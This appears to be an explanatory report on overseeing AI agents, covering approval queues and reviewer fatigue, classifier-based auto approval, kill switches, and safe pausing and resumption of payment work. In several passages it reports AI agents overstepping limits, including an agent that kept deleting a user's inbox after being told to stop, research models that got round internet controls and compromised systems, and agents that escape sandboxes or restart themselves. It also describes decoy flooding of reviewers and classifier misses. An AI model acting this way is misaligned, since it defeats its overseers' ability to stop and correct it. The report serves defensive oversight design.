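Here `ℓ` is the number of requests the reviewer has handled and `C` is her capacity. Up to `C`, she catches every dangerous action. After that, each request lowers her chance of catching one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, her chance is 60% at her 45th request and 20% from her 65th onwards.

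Turan combined this reviewer with 125 example actions by coding agents, chosen to be difficult. He labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as forbidden. A language model scored the risk of the unclear ones, fixed rules scored the rest, and every action above a chosen score went to the simulated reviewer. With a high cut-off, dangerous actions run without review. With a low one, they reach a reviewer who is too tired to catch them. The best result lay between the two:

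| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The finance department's new limit shows the trade-off. Suppose the steward has a capacity of 25. With 24 requests a day under the old limit, she catches every harmful payment she sees, but she never sees the fake supplier's invoices for €4,000 to €9,000. The lower limit sends her those invoices too, but it raises her load to 103 requests a day. With no rest, the formula gives an average catch rate of about 55% for both the newly covered payments and the original group. The lower limit is worth it only if the newly covered payments include at least about five harmful ones for every six in the original group.

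An attacker can exploit the same weakness by sending harmless requests as decoys before a harmful one. In Turan's simulation, a policy that escalates 88% of routine actions lets the harmful action through 40% of the time after 50 decoys, while a policy that escalates 26% stays safe until about 100. A fraudster could try this by sending small invoices from newly registered accounts over a morning, so the company should limit how many requests one sender can add to the queue.

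None of this was measured on real people. Turan acknowledges that the fatigue curve is an assumption and that the result follows from it. The assumption that a fresh reviewer never errs is far too generous, given that Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the beginning. Turan also labelled the actions himself. When he had a language model label them as three different reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement).

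He also excludes cases such as bank fraud, where the truth eventually comes out, because a company can then measure whether people or software make better decisions. Invoice fraud is mostly like this. The company could use the method from Anthropic's experiment and occasionally slip in a test invoice with a false account number and the payment disabled. After a few months it would know how often its stewards catch these invoices at 10:00 and at 16:00, and could use those rates instead of an assumed curve to set the length of the queue.

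### Letting software approve

Anthropic has instead taken most approvals away from people. Its auto mode, which became the default for several Claude Code plans in August 2026, passes risky tool calls to a classifier. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and allowed six that they stopped.

Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, explains the design. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's hidden instructions. A fast first check flags anything doubtful, and a slower one then reasons about the flagged actions.

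The two checks together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff. They missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the work's history. A classifier could similarly treat the steward's approval of one payment to a new account as approval of the next.

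Results from elsewhere are less favourable. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests found that auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of the missed actions were file edits that never reached the classifier. Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode with help from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety. On Apollo's artificial attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

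Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice fits its experiment only if the reviewer has few such changes to check and enough time to check them properly.

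When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to ask a person. An invoice system needs the same kind of limit because an agent may split a refused payment into smaller ones and ask again. A steward who rejects the first request usually means to reject those too. Salerno and colleagues recommend giving users separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach.

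### Approving each action or interrupting

A person can also let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Experienced users of Claude Code seem to move towards this. Blockchain News, citing an early 2026 study by Anthropic, reports that new users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Over the same range, the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent rises from about 5% to 9%.

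Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes these users as stepping in when something seems unusual. The figures fit that description, but the approval settings could also explain them, because a user who approves each command can refuse a bad one at the prompt, while a user who has turned the prompts off can only interrupt. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints the study, adds that manual approval is the product's default, so some of the change may just be people adjusting the settings to their preferences. A count of interruptions also can't show whether they came in time.

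Noticing harm to files quickly is often not enough to undo it. In Zhong and colleagues' study, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that recorded when they noticed. But 40% of the reports that recorded whether recovery was possible described losses that nobody could fully restore. The agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the reports that recorded its reaction, so those users couldn't have counted on it to warn them.

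The choice between requiring approval and watching the agent depends on how fast the damage happens and whether the company can reverse it. Only an approval gate can stop a transfer in time. Watching suits the customer-service agent better. If it starts giving wrong answers about delivery times, a steward who notices after ten minutes can stop it and write to the affected customers. Approving every message would make all customers wait. Watching can also catch problems that no single request reveals.

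Most of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study combined these approaches. They set limits beforehand, followed some of the work and reviewed the result, taking more care when the stakes were higher or they trusted the agent less. The company could likewise require approval for payments to new accounts, allow ordinary payments up to a daily total, and have the steward watch the rest.

Interrupting an agent also requires a control that works even when the agent ignores instructions. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Her order was only more text for the model to interpret. A steward who wants to halt a payment run therefore needs a switch in the program that carries out the agent's tool calls.

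## Stopping one agent while the others continue

TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* uses the red emergency button beside a factory machine as its model for stopping agents. The button works because everything the machine does happens in one place. The accounts-payable agent is spread over several places, with its model on a provider's servers, its program in the company's cloud, and its payments going through the bank. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) makes the same point about powerful AI systems in general, which have "no single plug to pull". A glossary by NHIMG, a group concerned with the identities of software, therefore defines a kill switch as a set of measures, from revoking logins to restoring a safe configuration. A steward who has decided to intervene still has to choose how much to stop.

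### From one payment to the whole platform

Here are the main choices for the accounts-payable agent, roughly from narrowest to widest:

| Intervention | What stops | What continues | What the company needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one action | One payment | The agent's other invoices | An approval gate in front of the payment tool |
| Withdraw one tool | All of the agent's payments | Reading and matching invoices | Separate permissions for each tool, which the agent can't edit |
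| Require approval for everything | Any call that nobody has approved yet | Whatever the stewards have time to approve | Enough stewards |
| Pause one session | One run of the agent | Its other runs | An identifier for each run and a way to save its state |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | Access to every system that checks them | Other agents, and the agent's own program | A separate identity for each agent |
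| Cut its network access | Traffic between the agent and other systems | Agents elsewhere, and work on the agent's own machine | A sandbox or network segment of its own |
| Stop the platform | Every agent on it | Staff, and software that runs elsewhere | A way to work without the platform |

Whether pausing a session or withdrawing a tool stops more work depends on how the company has set up its agents. If one session handles the whole day's batch, pausing it stops more work than withdrawing the payment tool, because pausing also stops invoice reading.

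Requiring approval for every tool call can amount to a pause. Each invoice takes at least two calls, one to read the supplier register and one to pay, so 400 invoices produce at least 800 requests. At the 39 seconds per decision that Hossain and colleagues measured, a steward would need at least 8 hours and 40 minutes to answer them all. Requiring approval for every call suits an agent that acts a few times a day, or a short period in which the steward is working out what has gone wrong.

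Vendors use "kill switch" for several kinds of stop. PointGuard AI's *Kill Switch (AI)* includes stops that disable one tool or data source and leave the agent running. Straiker's *AI Agent Kill Switch* includes cutting off tool access, suspending the agent's session and taking the agent offline, but classes blocking a single action as a guardrail. A buyer who wants to pause an agent's payments but let it keep reading invoices should therefore ask whether a product can withdraw one tool at a time.

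Revoking credentials stops a single agent only if no other agent uses them. In *What Happens When an AI Agent Goes Rogue*, a post on a vendor's blog, Nnaa imagines a customer-service bot that jumps from 200 requests an hour to 5,000 in the middle of the night. If the company's agents share one API key, a secret string that a program sends to identify itself, replacing the key shuts out all of them. Giving each agent its own identity lets the company shut out just one. CrowdStrike, a security company, sells a service that issues such identities. According to SiliconANGLE, the service grants access only for the length of a task and never gives an agent more access than the person who started it.

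Revoking an agent's access still leaves two gaps. The agent's program keeps running, so it can continue calling its model and adding to the bill while every other system rejects its requests. Some systems also accept a login token until it expires, so an agent whose token has an hour left can keep using those systems for that hour.

Stopping an agent with broad access also means shutting off more. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the UK among others, recommends never giving agents broad or unrestricted access. If an accounts-payable agent has never been able to edit the supplier register, the steward does not need to shut off that access to stop it.

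### Two kill switches on the market

The governance vendor JetStream announced its "AI Kill Switch" on 27 July 2026. The product controls agents through their credentials. JetStream gives each agent its own entitlements (rights to use particular systems) and maps them in a file it calls a Blueprint. To decide what to revoke, the software checks who started the action, which agent carried it out, what the agent appears to be trying to do and which employee is accountable for it. In *JetStream Releases 'AI Kill Switch' to Shut Down Individual Agents*, JetStream Security claims that this halts one agent "in seconds" while the rest keep running, and that the stop is reversible. Reversing it restores the agent's access but doesn't retrieve any payment the agent has already made.

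CrowdStrike followed on 3 November, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an 'off switch' for misbehaving AI agents*. CrowdStrike's press release describes a more forceful stop, in which an administrator terminates the agent where it runs, blocks it from restarting and cuts its access to the company's network. The company called the switch "available today", but only part of it was ready. According to the same release, the software stops agents "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". The gateway is a checkpoint for traffic between agents and AI models, and an endpoint is a computer such as a laptop.

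CrowdStrike's product page, *Falcon Guardian*, describes a more limited switch than the release does. The switch cuts off access to chosen AI models and providers through the gateway, and stopping agents by type is "coming soon". If the accounts-payable and customer-service agents use the same model through that gateway, cutting off the model stops both. The planned version might still stop every copy of an agent when only one is misbehaving, because it would work by type.

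| | JetStream | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|
| What it cuts off now | One agent's access rights | Chosen AI models or providers, at the gateway |
| Restarting | Not addressed | Policy blocks a relaunch on a chosen computer or group of computers |
| Reversible | Yes, according to JetStream | Not stated |
| Record | Every action by every user and agent, with the time | Every use of the switch |
| Still planned | Nothing listed | Stopping the agent on the endpoint; gateway stops by agent type |
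| Independent test cited | None | None |

CrowdStrike already has some control on the endpoint. Companies can define which types of agent may run on the computers they manage, according to an earlier CrowdStrike post. The agents whose internal controls CrowdStrike supports, such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, are coding tools. CrowdStrike still lists as a future feature the discovery of agents in cloud workloads and Kubernetes, where a company would probably run an accounts-payable agent.

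In September, a CrowdStrike executive told SiliconANGLE that the company had no kill switch in the form customers might expect. The product it launched in November only partly fills that gap. JetStream describes something closer to a true targeted stop, but the only evidence is the company's own description. Neither company gives a measured stopping time, a count of agents stopped by mistake or the result of a trial in a customer's business. A buyer could run a useful test in an afternoon by starting three agents, stopping one and checking whether the other two finish their work.

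TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists similar functions from Straiker, Trust3 AI, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco. ServiceNow's product can also deactivate agents. Trust3's switch can activate automatically when an agent's security score falls below a threshold.

### Pressing the button in time

Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews that stopping an agent is easier than "knowing which one to stop, in time" and proving afterwards what it did (*CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*).

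The company's monitor raises about eight alarms a day, nearly all of them false, so an alarm shouldn't automatically stop the whole agent. Automatically holding only the suspicious payment disrupts far less work, and a steward can decide whether to stop anything more.

OpenAI has a rule that falls between the two. An opinion article in Gulf News reports that, for its most severe alerts, OpenAI wants the relevant activity paused unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false. The activity is therefore paused even if responders are unsure or the steward is away. But the accounts-payable agent makes 25 payments in half an hour, so under a rule like OpenAI's, the company should hold the suspicious payment at once and use the 30 minutes to decide about the rest.

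The nearest thing to a measurement of interruption comes from robotics. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested a control layer for embodied agents, which are AI systems that act through a robot's body. The agent proposes an action, and a package of code defines how the robot would carry it out. Before the robot moves, the layer checks whether the package may run at all and then whether this use of it complies with the rules. It keeps watching while the robot works, and can respond in five ways:

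`Intervene(observations, rules) → {continue, pause, stop, rollback, handover}`

Rollback returns a robot to an earlier safe state, and handover gives control to a person. Robots need these options because stopping in place is sometimes dangerous, for example when an arm is holding a heavy object over someone's head.

The researchers ran 1,000 randomised trials in simulation:

| Measure | Result |
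|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions intercepted | 96.2% |
| Violations detected during a run | 61.3% |
| Unsafe runs that carried on after conditions changed | 22.2%, down from 100% without the layer |
| Successful recoveries | 90.7% |

Five other designs served as comparisons. Those that also checked actions in advance did so equally well, but none of the five detected violations once the robot was moving. This is the useful finding for an organisation that relies only on approving actions in advance. It follows largely from the designs, though, because a system that doesn't monitor a run can't detect violations during it.

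The detection rate is less informative than it looks. Qin and colleagues set the probability that the simulated detector would notice a violation, and the average of their settings was 60%. The simulation returned 61.3%, slightly more because a violation that lasts gives the detector another chance. If each check notices a violation with probability `s`, the chance of noticing it within `k` checks is

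`1 − (1 − s)ᵏ`

With `s` at 0.6, that gives 84% after two checks and 94% after three. By this formula, monitoring is more useful for the company's customer-service agent, whose wrong answers about delivery times continue until someone stops them, than for a bank transfer, which may be complete before the second check. The formula assumes that each check is independent, but a monitor that misreads an invoice once will probably misread it the same way again.

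The study used no physical robots and covers only one agent at a time, leaving agents that share resources for future work. It therefore gives some support to the idea of a layer that can pause, stop and hand over, but it can't show whether other agents would keep running undisturbed.

### When the problem outlives the agent

A steward who stops only one agent assumes that the problem is confined to that agent. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, doubts that this is always true. It published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace this advice.

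According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on agent activity immediately, but ending the agent's own process may not achieve this. Gulf News paraphrases the NCSC as saying that an emergency control may also have to restrict network access and disconnect agents from the infrastructure that runs their models.

An agent's work can continue after the steward kills its process. Kubernetes normally restarts a stopped container, so the agent may be back within seconds. The agent may have written a script that runs every hour, or started a second agent. It may also have escaped its sandbox. DIGIT reports that the NCSC warns of agents that find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them.

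Cutting the connection to the model stops every process that needs the model to choose its next step, wherever it is running. It doesn't stop the hourly script, which is ordinary code, so the company has to cut the script's network access as well. It also doesn't work if the agent can reach a different model. At the strictest of the NCSC's four levels of network restriction, the agent has no outside connection and uses a model on the organisation's own machines. Disconnecting from the internet won't stop that agent, so the company needs a separate way to shut off the model.

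This is a strong argument against relying on a stop that only ends a process, and it somewhat favours CrowdStrike's gateway, which cuts the model off. It is a weaker argument against targeted stops in general. If the company gives the accounts-payable agent its own sandbox, network rules and account with the model provider, it can cut all three without affecting customer service. The NCSC recommends much of this preparation. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the NCSC advises giving each agent its own identity, and DIGIT reports that it wants network access denied by default where possible, with only the required connections allowed. The NCSC's scale for computing runs from agents that share a machine with other work to agents on dedicated hardware. If a company's agents share machines, it can't isolate one agent's machine without also stopping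 the other work on it.

The NCSC also asks organisations to make it easy for outsiders to tell whose agent is contacting them. A supplier who receives 300 strange emails may notice the fault before the steward does, and needs to know who to call.

A developer can't rely on stopping one agent unless it is confident that the problem is confined to that agent. According to Gulf News, OpenAI research models with reduced safeguards got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity tests in July 2026, and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI says the incident affected neither customer data nor the operation of its products. The executive who spoke to SiliconANGLE put the number of agents involved at between 1,000 and 1,400, so stopping one would have achieved little.

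The stops that followed were wide:

- In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement-learning training (learning by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. *Path to Astra* (2026), its post about the model GPT-6 Astra, adds that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.
- In September, after an agent in training had evaded an internet restriction, OpenAI stopped the run in question. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), quotes its decision to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. OpenAI set no end date and made resumption depend on further safeguards.

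Even these pauses were limited. The August one covered one kind of training, and the September one applied to the most capable models and, on the natural reading, to work in which they use tools. In effect, OpenAI withdrew tools from a whole class of models, which is the second intervention in the table applied very broadly. OpenAI could also wait, because customers don't notice on the same day that a training run has stopped. When an agent that pays bills or answers customer service messages stops, suppliers notice the unpaid bill and customers notice within minutes.

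### Payments held, invoices still read

Suppose that at 11:00 the steward finds that the accounts-payable agent has asked to change two suppliers' bank details, and nobody knows why. Whatever misled the agent may also affect its payments, so holding those two requests isn't enough, but stopping the platform would cut off customer service. She therefore withdraws the agent's tools for paying suppliers, editing the register and sending email. The agent can still read invoices and match them to purchase orders.

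The fault takes until 15:00 to find. At 50 invoices an hour, 200 payments pile up. Suppose 5% of these, or 10, are due that day. The agent lists them, and a clerk checks each one and pays it through the bank's website. At six minutes each, that takes her an hour.

If the steward had stopped the agent completely, nobody would know which ten were urgent. The clerk would spend 3 hours and 20 minutes opening all 200, at a minute each, before paying anyone. Letting the agent keep reading saves most of that time.

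The clerk can't fully trust the list, because the agent that made it is under suspicion. A fraudster whose invoice misled the agent may well have marked it "due today", which would put it at the top of her pile. She should take the account number from a copy of the register made before the trouble began, and phone the supplier if the invoice shows a different number. If the agent has left an urgent invoice off the list, the company will probably just owe a late fee, which is an acceptable risk for an afternoon.

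Falling back on staff works less well the longer the stop lasts, because invoices that could wait on Monday come due later in the week. Assume that the company normally pays on arrival and that each day's 400 invoices fall due evenly over 20 working days, starting with the day they arrive. A full stop then produces this workload:

| Day of the stop | Invoices due that day | Clerk time at six minutes each |
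|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 hours |
| 2 | 40 | 4 hours |
| 4 | 80 | 8 hours |
| 10 | 200 | 20 hours |
| 20 | 400 | 40 hours |

One clerk can cope for four days. By the fourth week the company needs five clerks, and it may no longer employ that many people who know the job. The table leaves out opening and sorting the invoices, so it applies only if the agent is still allowed to read them.

The clerk also needs her own login to the bank. If she can reach the bank only through the agent's platform or with its credentials, stopping the agent may lock her out too. She has to mark each invoice as paid in a record the agent reads, or the agent may pay it again when it restarts. Stopping the agent doesn't recall payments it sent before 11:00, so those need separate attention.

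### When other agents depend on the stopped one

The customer-service agent keeps running while the accounts-payable agent is stopped, but it may no longer work properly. Suppose it issues refunds by requesting the transfer from the accounts-payable agent. Once the steward withdraws the payment tool, the customer-service agent continues to answer messages and promise refunds that nobody sends, while its dashboard shows normal activity.

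The customer-service agent may also make things worse when its refund requests fail. It might resend them every minute, leaving hundreds of duplicates queued for when the payment tool returns, or it might offer store credit that it was never meant to give.

Sometimes the other agents continue working from bad information. For example, the company might have a third agent that keeps the supplier register up to date, and the steward stops it over a suspicious edit. The accounts-payable agent then keeps paying from a register that nobody is correcting. A supplier who changed banks last week gets paid into a closed account. If the suspicious edit is still in the register, the accounts-payable agent may send money to a fraudster even after the stop. The steward therefore has to hold payments to every supplier whose details the stopped agent changed, which pauses part of the accounts-payable agent's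 work as well.

Delegated work is harder to see. Before it stopped, the accounts-payable agent may have asked a second agent to chase 40 suppliers for missing purchase-order numbers. The second agent has its own identity and valid credentials, so revoking the first agent's entitlements doesn't stop the second. To stop the whole task, the company needs a record of which agent started which, and a way to follow that chain.

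PointGuard recommends that when a company stops an agent, it alert the systems that depend on that agent, and that it decide in advance what those systems should do. For refunds, the customer-service agent could receive a notice that transfers are down and tell customers to expect their money in three days. The accounts-payable agent could receive the list of register entries in doubt and send those payments to the steward.

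The company can find most of these links by stopping each agent in turn for an hour during a quiet period and seeing what else fails. This takes three hours with three agents, but 300 hours with 300. It also misses pairs of agents that can cover for each other, because nothing else fails until both are stopped.

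## Resuming paused work without repeating or losing it

At 15:00 the steward has found the fault in the accounts-payable agent and wants the agent to resume work. Most of the 200 waiting payments are simple because the agent had not started sending them. The few it was sending when she stopped it are harder. Restarting them may pay a supplier twice, and skipping them may leave a supplier unpaid.

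### What the company has to save

Take invoice A-2291, for €8,400. To continue it from the middle, the company needs:

- the conversation, meaning everything the model has read and written about the invoice
- the position in the workflow, such as "matched to a purchase order, ready to pay"
- the files the agent was working on, such as a spreadsheet of the day's payments
- the pending calls, including any payment request the bank hasn't answered
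- the approvals, with a note of whether the agent has already used each one

The first three can go in a checkpoint. Pending calls and approvals also need a record that stays current when the agent goes back to an earlier checkpoint. A checkpoint saved at 10:55 can't include a payment that the agent sent at 10:56.

### Three ways to save a run

In LangGraph, a framework for building agents, a developer divides the agent's work into steps called nodes. When a node calls `interrupt()`, LangGraph saves a checkpoint of the agent's state and waits until someone sends an answer, however long that takes. LangChain, the company that makes LangGraph, warns that the node then restarts from its first line, not the line where it stopped. If a node emails the supplier and then asks for approval, the supplier gets a second email when the steward answers. LangChain advises developers to put such actions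 after the interrupt or in a separate node.

Temporal instead records every completed step, an approach known as durable execution. To make the payment, the agent's program sends a command to Temporal's server, which schedules the payment and logs what happens. After a crash, the program runs again from the beginning but takes the results of completed steps from the log, so it reaches the point of the crash without redoing them. The log is in a database, so it also survives a server crash.

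This works only if the program makes the same choices on every run, but a language model's output may vary. Developers therefore run model calls as "activities", steps whose results Temporal records. A company can use both products together, because Temporal's *LangGraph integration* can run LangGraph nodes as activities.

A company can also save the whole sandbox, including its files and running processes. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) describes a system called Crab that does this. A sandbox copy includes things the framework doesn't track, such as a half-written spreadsheet. Crab also gives a restored agent the model's earlier responses to keep it from repeating its actions.

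None of these copies includes the bank's records.

### One invoice, paid twice

The worst time to stop the agent is just after it has sent a payment:

1. At 10:59:58 the program saves a checkpoint that marks the invoice as ready to pay.
2. At 10:59:59 it sends the bank a request for €8,400, and the bank makes the transfer.
3. At 11:00:00 the steward stops the agent, before the program has saved the bank's confirmation.
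4. At 15:00 the agent resumes from the checkpoint, finds the invoice ready to pay and sends the request again.

The supplier now has €16,800. If the agent instead saved "paid" before sending the request and stopped between the two steps, the record would show a payment that the bank never received.

Khan tested this gap by killing a program either before an action, just after it, or after the framework had recorded it. The resumed program repeated the action every time in the second case and never in the other two.

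The usual protection is an idempotency key, a label that the program sends with the request. The bank stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the bank returns the first result and moves no money. The company's program can build the key from facts that don't change between attempts:

`supplier number + invoice number + instalment number`

Both requests for A-2291 then carry the key `S0417-A2291-1`, so the second has no effect. The instalment number lets the company pay a second instalment of the same invoice. The key must not contain the time of the request, because that would make each attempt look new.

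The company should ask how long its bank keeps the keys, since a payment paused on Friday may not resume until Monday. If the bank doesn't accept keys, the program can search for the payment before sending it again, but the search may miss a request that is still on its way.

Durable execution still requires an idempotency key. Khan points out that Temporal may run an activity more than once and relies on the developer to supply the key. The program can still crash after the bank pays but before Temporal records the payment, and a retry without the key could then pay twice.

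### When the model writes a different request

An idempotency key works only if the repeated request carries the same key. An ordinary program can repeat a request exactly, but Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *ACRFence* that an agent often can't, because the model writes the request again after a restore. If the model also makes up the payment reference, it will probably make up a new one, and the bank will treat the request as a new payment. Setting the model's randomness to zero doesn't guarantee identical text, because rounding in the graphics chips can differ between runs.

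The researchers tested this with Claude Code running on an open model, Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that rejected repeated references. All 10 runs that were restored to a checkpoint paid twice, while none of the 10 without a restore did. Ten trials on one setup can't show how often this happens in practice. But they also found user reports of repeated tool calls or similar faults in 12 agent frameworks, none of which guaranteed that a tool call would take effect only once.

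A restore can also bring back a single-use approval that the agent has already used. In two trials, a service that checked only the approval's signature accepted it again both times. A service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every reuse.

The proposed remedy, ACRFence, sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log. If the call differs from a logged one only in details such as a timestamp or reference number, ACRFence returns the old result without repeating the action. If the amount or recipient has changed, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. It also warns an agent that is about to reuse an approval.

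Zheng and colleagues haven't built or tested ACRFence, and acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call. For invoices, the company can avoid most of the problem by letting the model choose only which invoice to pay. Ordinary code then looks up the amount and account and builds the key. A comparison by a second model would be more useful for actions that have no natural number, such as sending an email whose wording changes each time.

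### What frameworks promise and what they do

Khan proposes a contract for any framework that pauses and resumes work. It has six properties:

| Property | What it means for an invoice |
|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The run continues from the last saved state, with the purchase order still matched |
| Effect exactly-once | The payment goes out no more than once, however often the run stops |
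| Fork determinism | If a steward deliberately reopens a decision and changes her answer, the new run follows the new answer |
| Checkpoint validity | The framework refuses to save malformed data |
| Consume-once | One approval releases one payment, even if the steward's click arrives twice |
| Recovery determinism | Two recoveries from the same record skip and repeat the same steps |

A framework that refused every attempt to resume would satisfy all six, so Khan also requires that runs eventually finish. The framework must also let the caller mark an answer as a repeat or as a new decision. Suppose a second "yes" arrives for the same step. The framework should ignore it if the network delivered one click twice, but should run the step again if someone wants that. Khan proves that no framework can handle both cases correctly when the two messages are identical.

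Khan tested five frameworks in July 2026, mostly with simple programs in place of language models:

| Framework | Result |
|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Repeated nothing after an ordinary pause, but repeated completed work after a crash, ignored a changed answer and saved malformed data without an error |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Repeated completed work with both of its ways of saving, although the documentation for one says it won't |
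| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Passed every property tested with one way of pausing; with the other, repeated the start of a step, as its documentation warns |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Repeated nothing, but couldn't resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Passed the three properties tested |

LangGraph repeated a task after a crash even when its result was already in the database. In 80 runs with two Claude models, Khan approved an action, went back to the saved decision and submitted an edited version. Every time, LangGraph ignored the edit and ran the original action again. A steward who went back to change a payment from €8,400 to €4,800 could therefore send €8,400 twice.

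CrewAI's fault would be hard to see on a dashboard. In one test, CrewAI's saved counter ended at 11, the correct total for a run without repeats, but a separate log showed that the first step had run twice. The evening comparison with the bank statement would catch a duplicate like this.

One approval could also release several payments if the approval application gets no reply and sends the steward's click to a second copy of the agent's program. When Khan had 16 processes answer the same LangGraph pause at once, the approved action ran 16 times in each of ten trials, with either of two databases. The approval stays usable while the approved step is running, so a slow payment request leaves more time for a duplicate.

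Khan's repair makes each process claim the approval in the shared database before starting the step. The database accepts only one claim, and the action ran once in every trial with the repair. The repair is an optional setting in REMIT, Khan's package for LangGraph.

When Khan killed the process while it was waiting for the steward's approval, all three frameworks that support this kind of wait kept the pause and later ran the action once. Leaving an approval pending overnight is therefore safer than having the process crash during a payment.

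DBOS, a durable-execution system, passed every test Khan ran on it. It took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph to act on the steward's answer, but the extra time hardly matters when she has spent several minutes on a phone call.

Khan works alone, wrote both the contract and the repair, and hadn't released the test code when the paper appeared. LangChain has since released newer versions of LangGraph. A company can check its own version by starting a test payment, killing the program at different moments, resuming it and counting the payments at the bank.

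### Taking the files back with the conversation

Sometimes the steward wants the agent to resume from before a mistake. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this possible by saving the conversation and the agent's files together before each decision the model makes. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system restores the conversation and files, then adds the note. It takes earlier results from a log, so it doesn't repeat the calls that produced them.

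The team tested GPT-5.4 on 82 software-engineering assignments that it had adapted from existing tests. It also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Assignments completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Restores the conversation but not the files | 43.9% |
| Restores the files but not the conversation | 65.9% |
| Restores both but leaves out the note | 51.2% |

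Restoring only the conversation was worse than not rewinding at all, because the agent then worked with files it had changed but had no record of changing. The same could happen if the steward returned the accounts-payable agent to 10:50 but left its 10:55 edits in the supplier register, and the agent might then treat its own mistake as correct data.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an established set of tasks, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had failed repeatedly and continued each one both with AgentRewind and by simply carrying on. AgentRewind rescued 30% of them, compared with 8% for carrying on.

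Each time the agent submitted its work in the main test, it received feedback on which requirement it had failed. An accounts-payable agent gets no such feedback when it misreads an invoice, so it may not detect that it should go back. AgentRewind also restores only files in the agent's workspace, so it could recover the payment spreadsheet but not recall a transfer.

### Undoing, compensating and holding back

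How the company recovers from a mistake depends on the action:

| Action | Example | What the company can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Marking an invoice as matched | Restore the old value |
| Can only be compensated | Charging a customer twice | Refund the second charge, though the customer has been without the money for a few days |
| Irreversible | Emailing bank details to the wrong supplier | Warn those affected |

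Whether a payment can be reversed can depend as much on the recipient as on the action itself. An honest supplier that receives €8,400 twice can return the money or deduct it from the next invoice, while a fraudster will keep it. The company should therefore treat a transfer as irreversible until it has verified the recipient's account. A refund also needs its own idempotency key, or a resumed agent may issue it twice.

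Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built a system that waits before it makes actions final. It groups related actions and handles each group in four stages:

1. The agent works through its calls. Atomix carries out reversible actions at once, along with those it can compensate. It holds irreversible ones and tells the agent that they are queued.
2. When every call has returned, Atomix closes the group, so the agent can't add anything to it.
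3. Atomix waits until no earlier work can still change the same records, such as another agent's edit to the supplier's details.
4. If all is well, Atomix releases the held actions. If not, it discards them and undoes or compensates the others in reverse order.

If the steward stops a payment during the first three stages, the money has not left the company. The agent has to distinguish "queued" from "paid", or it may tell the supplier that the money is on its way.

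The researchers tested whether each method would hold back an email when the work behind it failed or became outdated:

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Compensating afterwards | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix, with the email labelled as the wrong kind of action | 300 |

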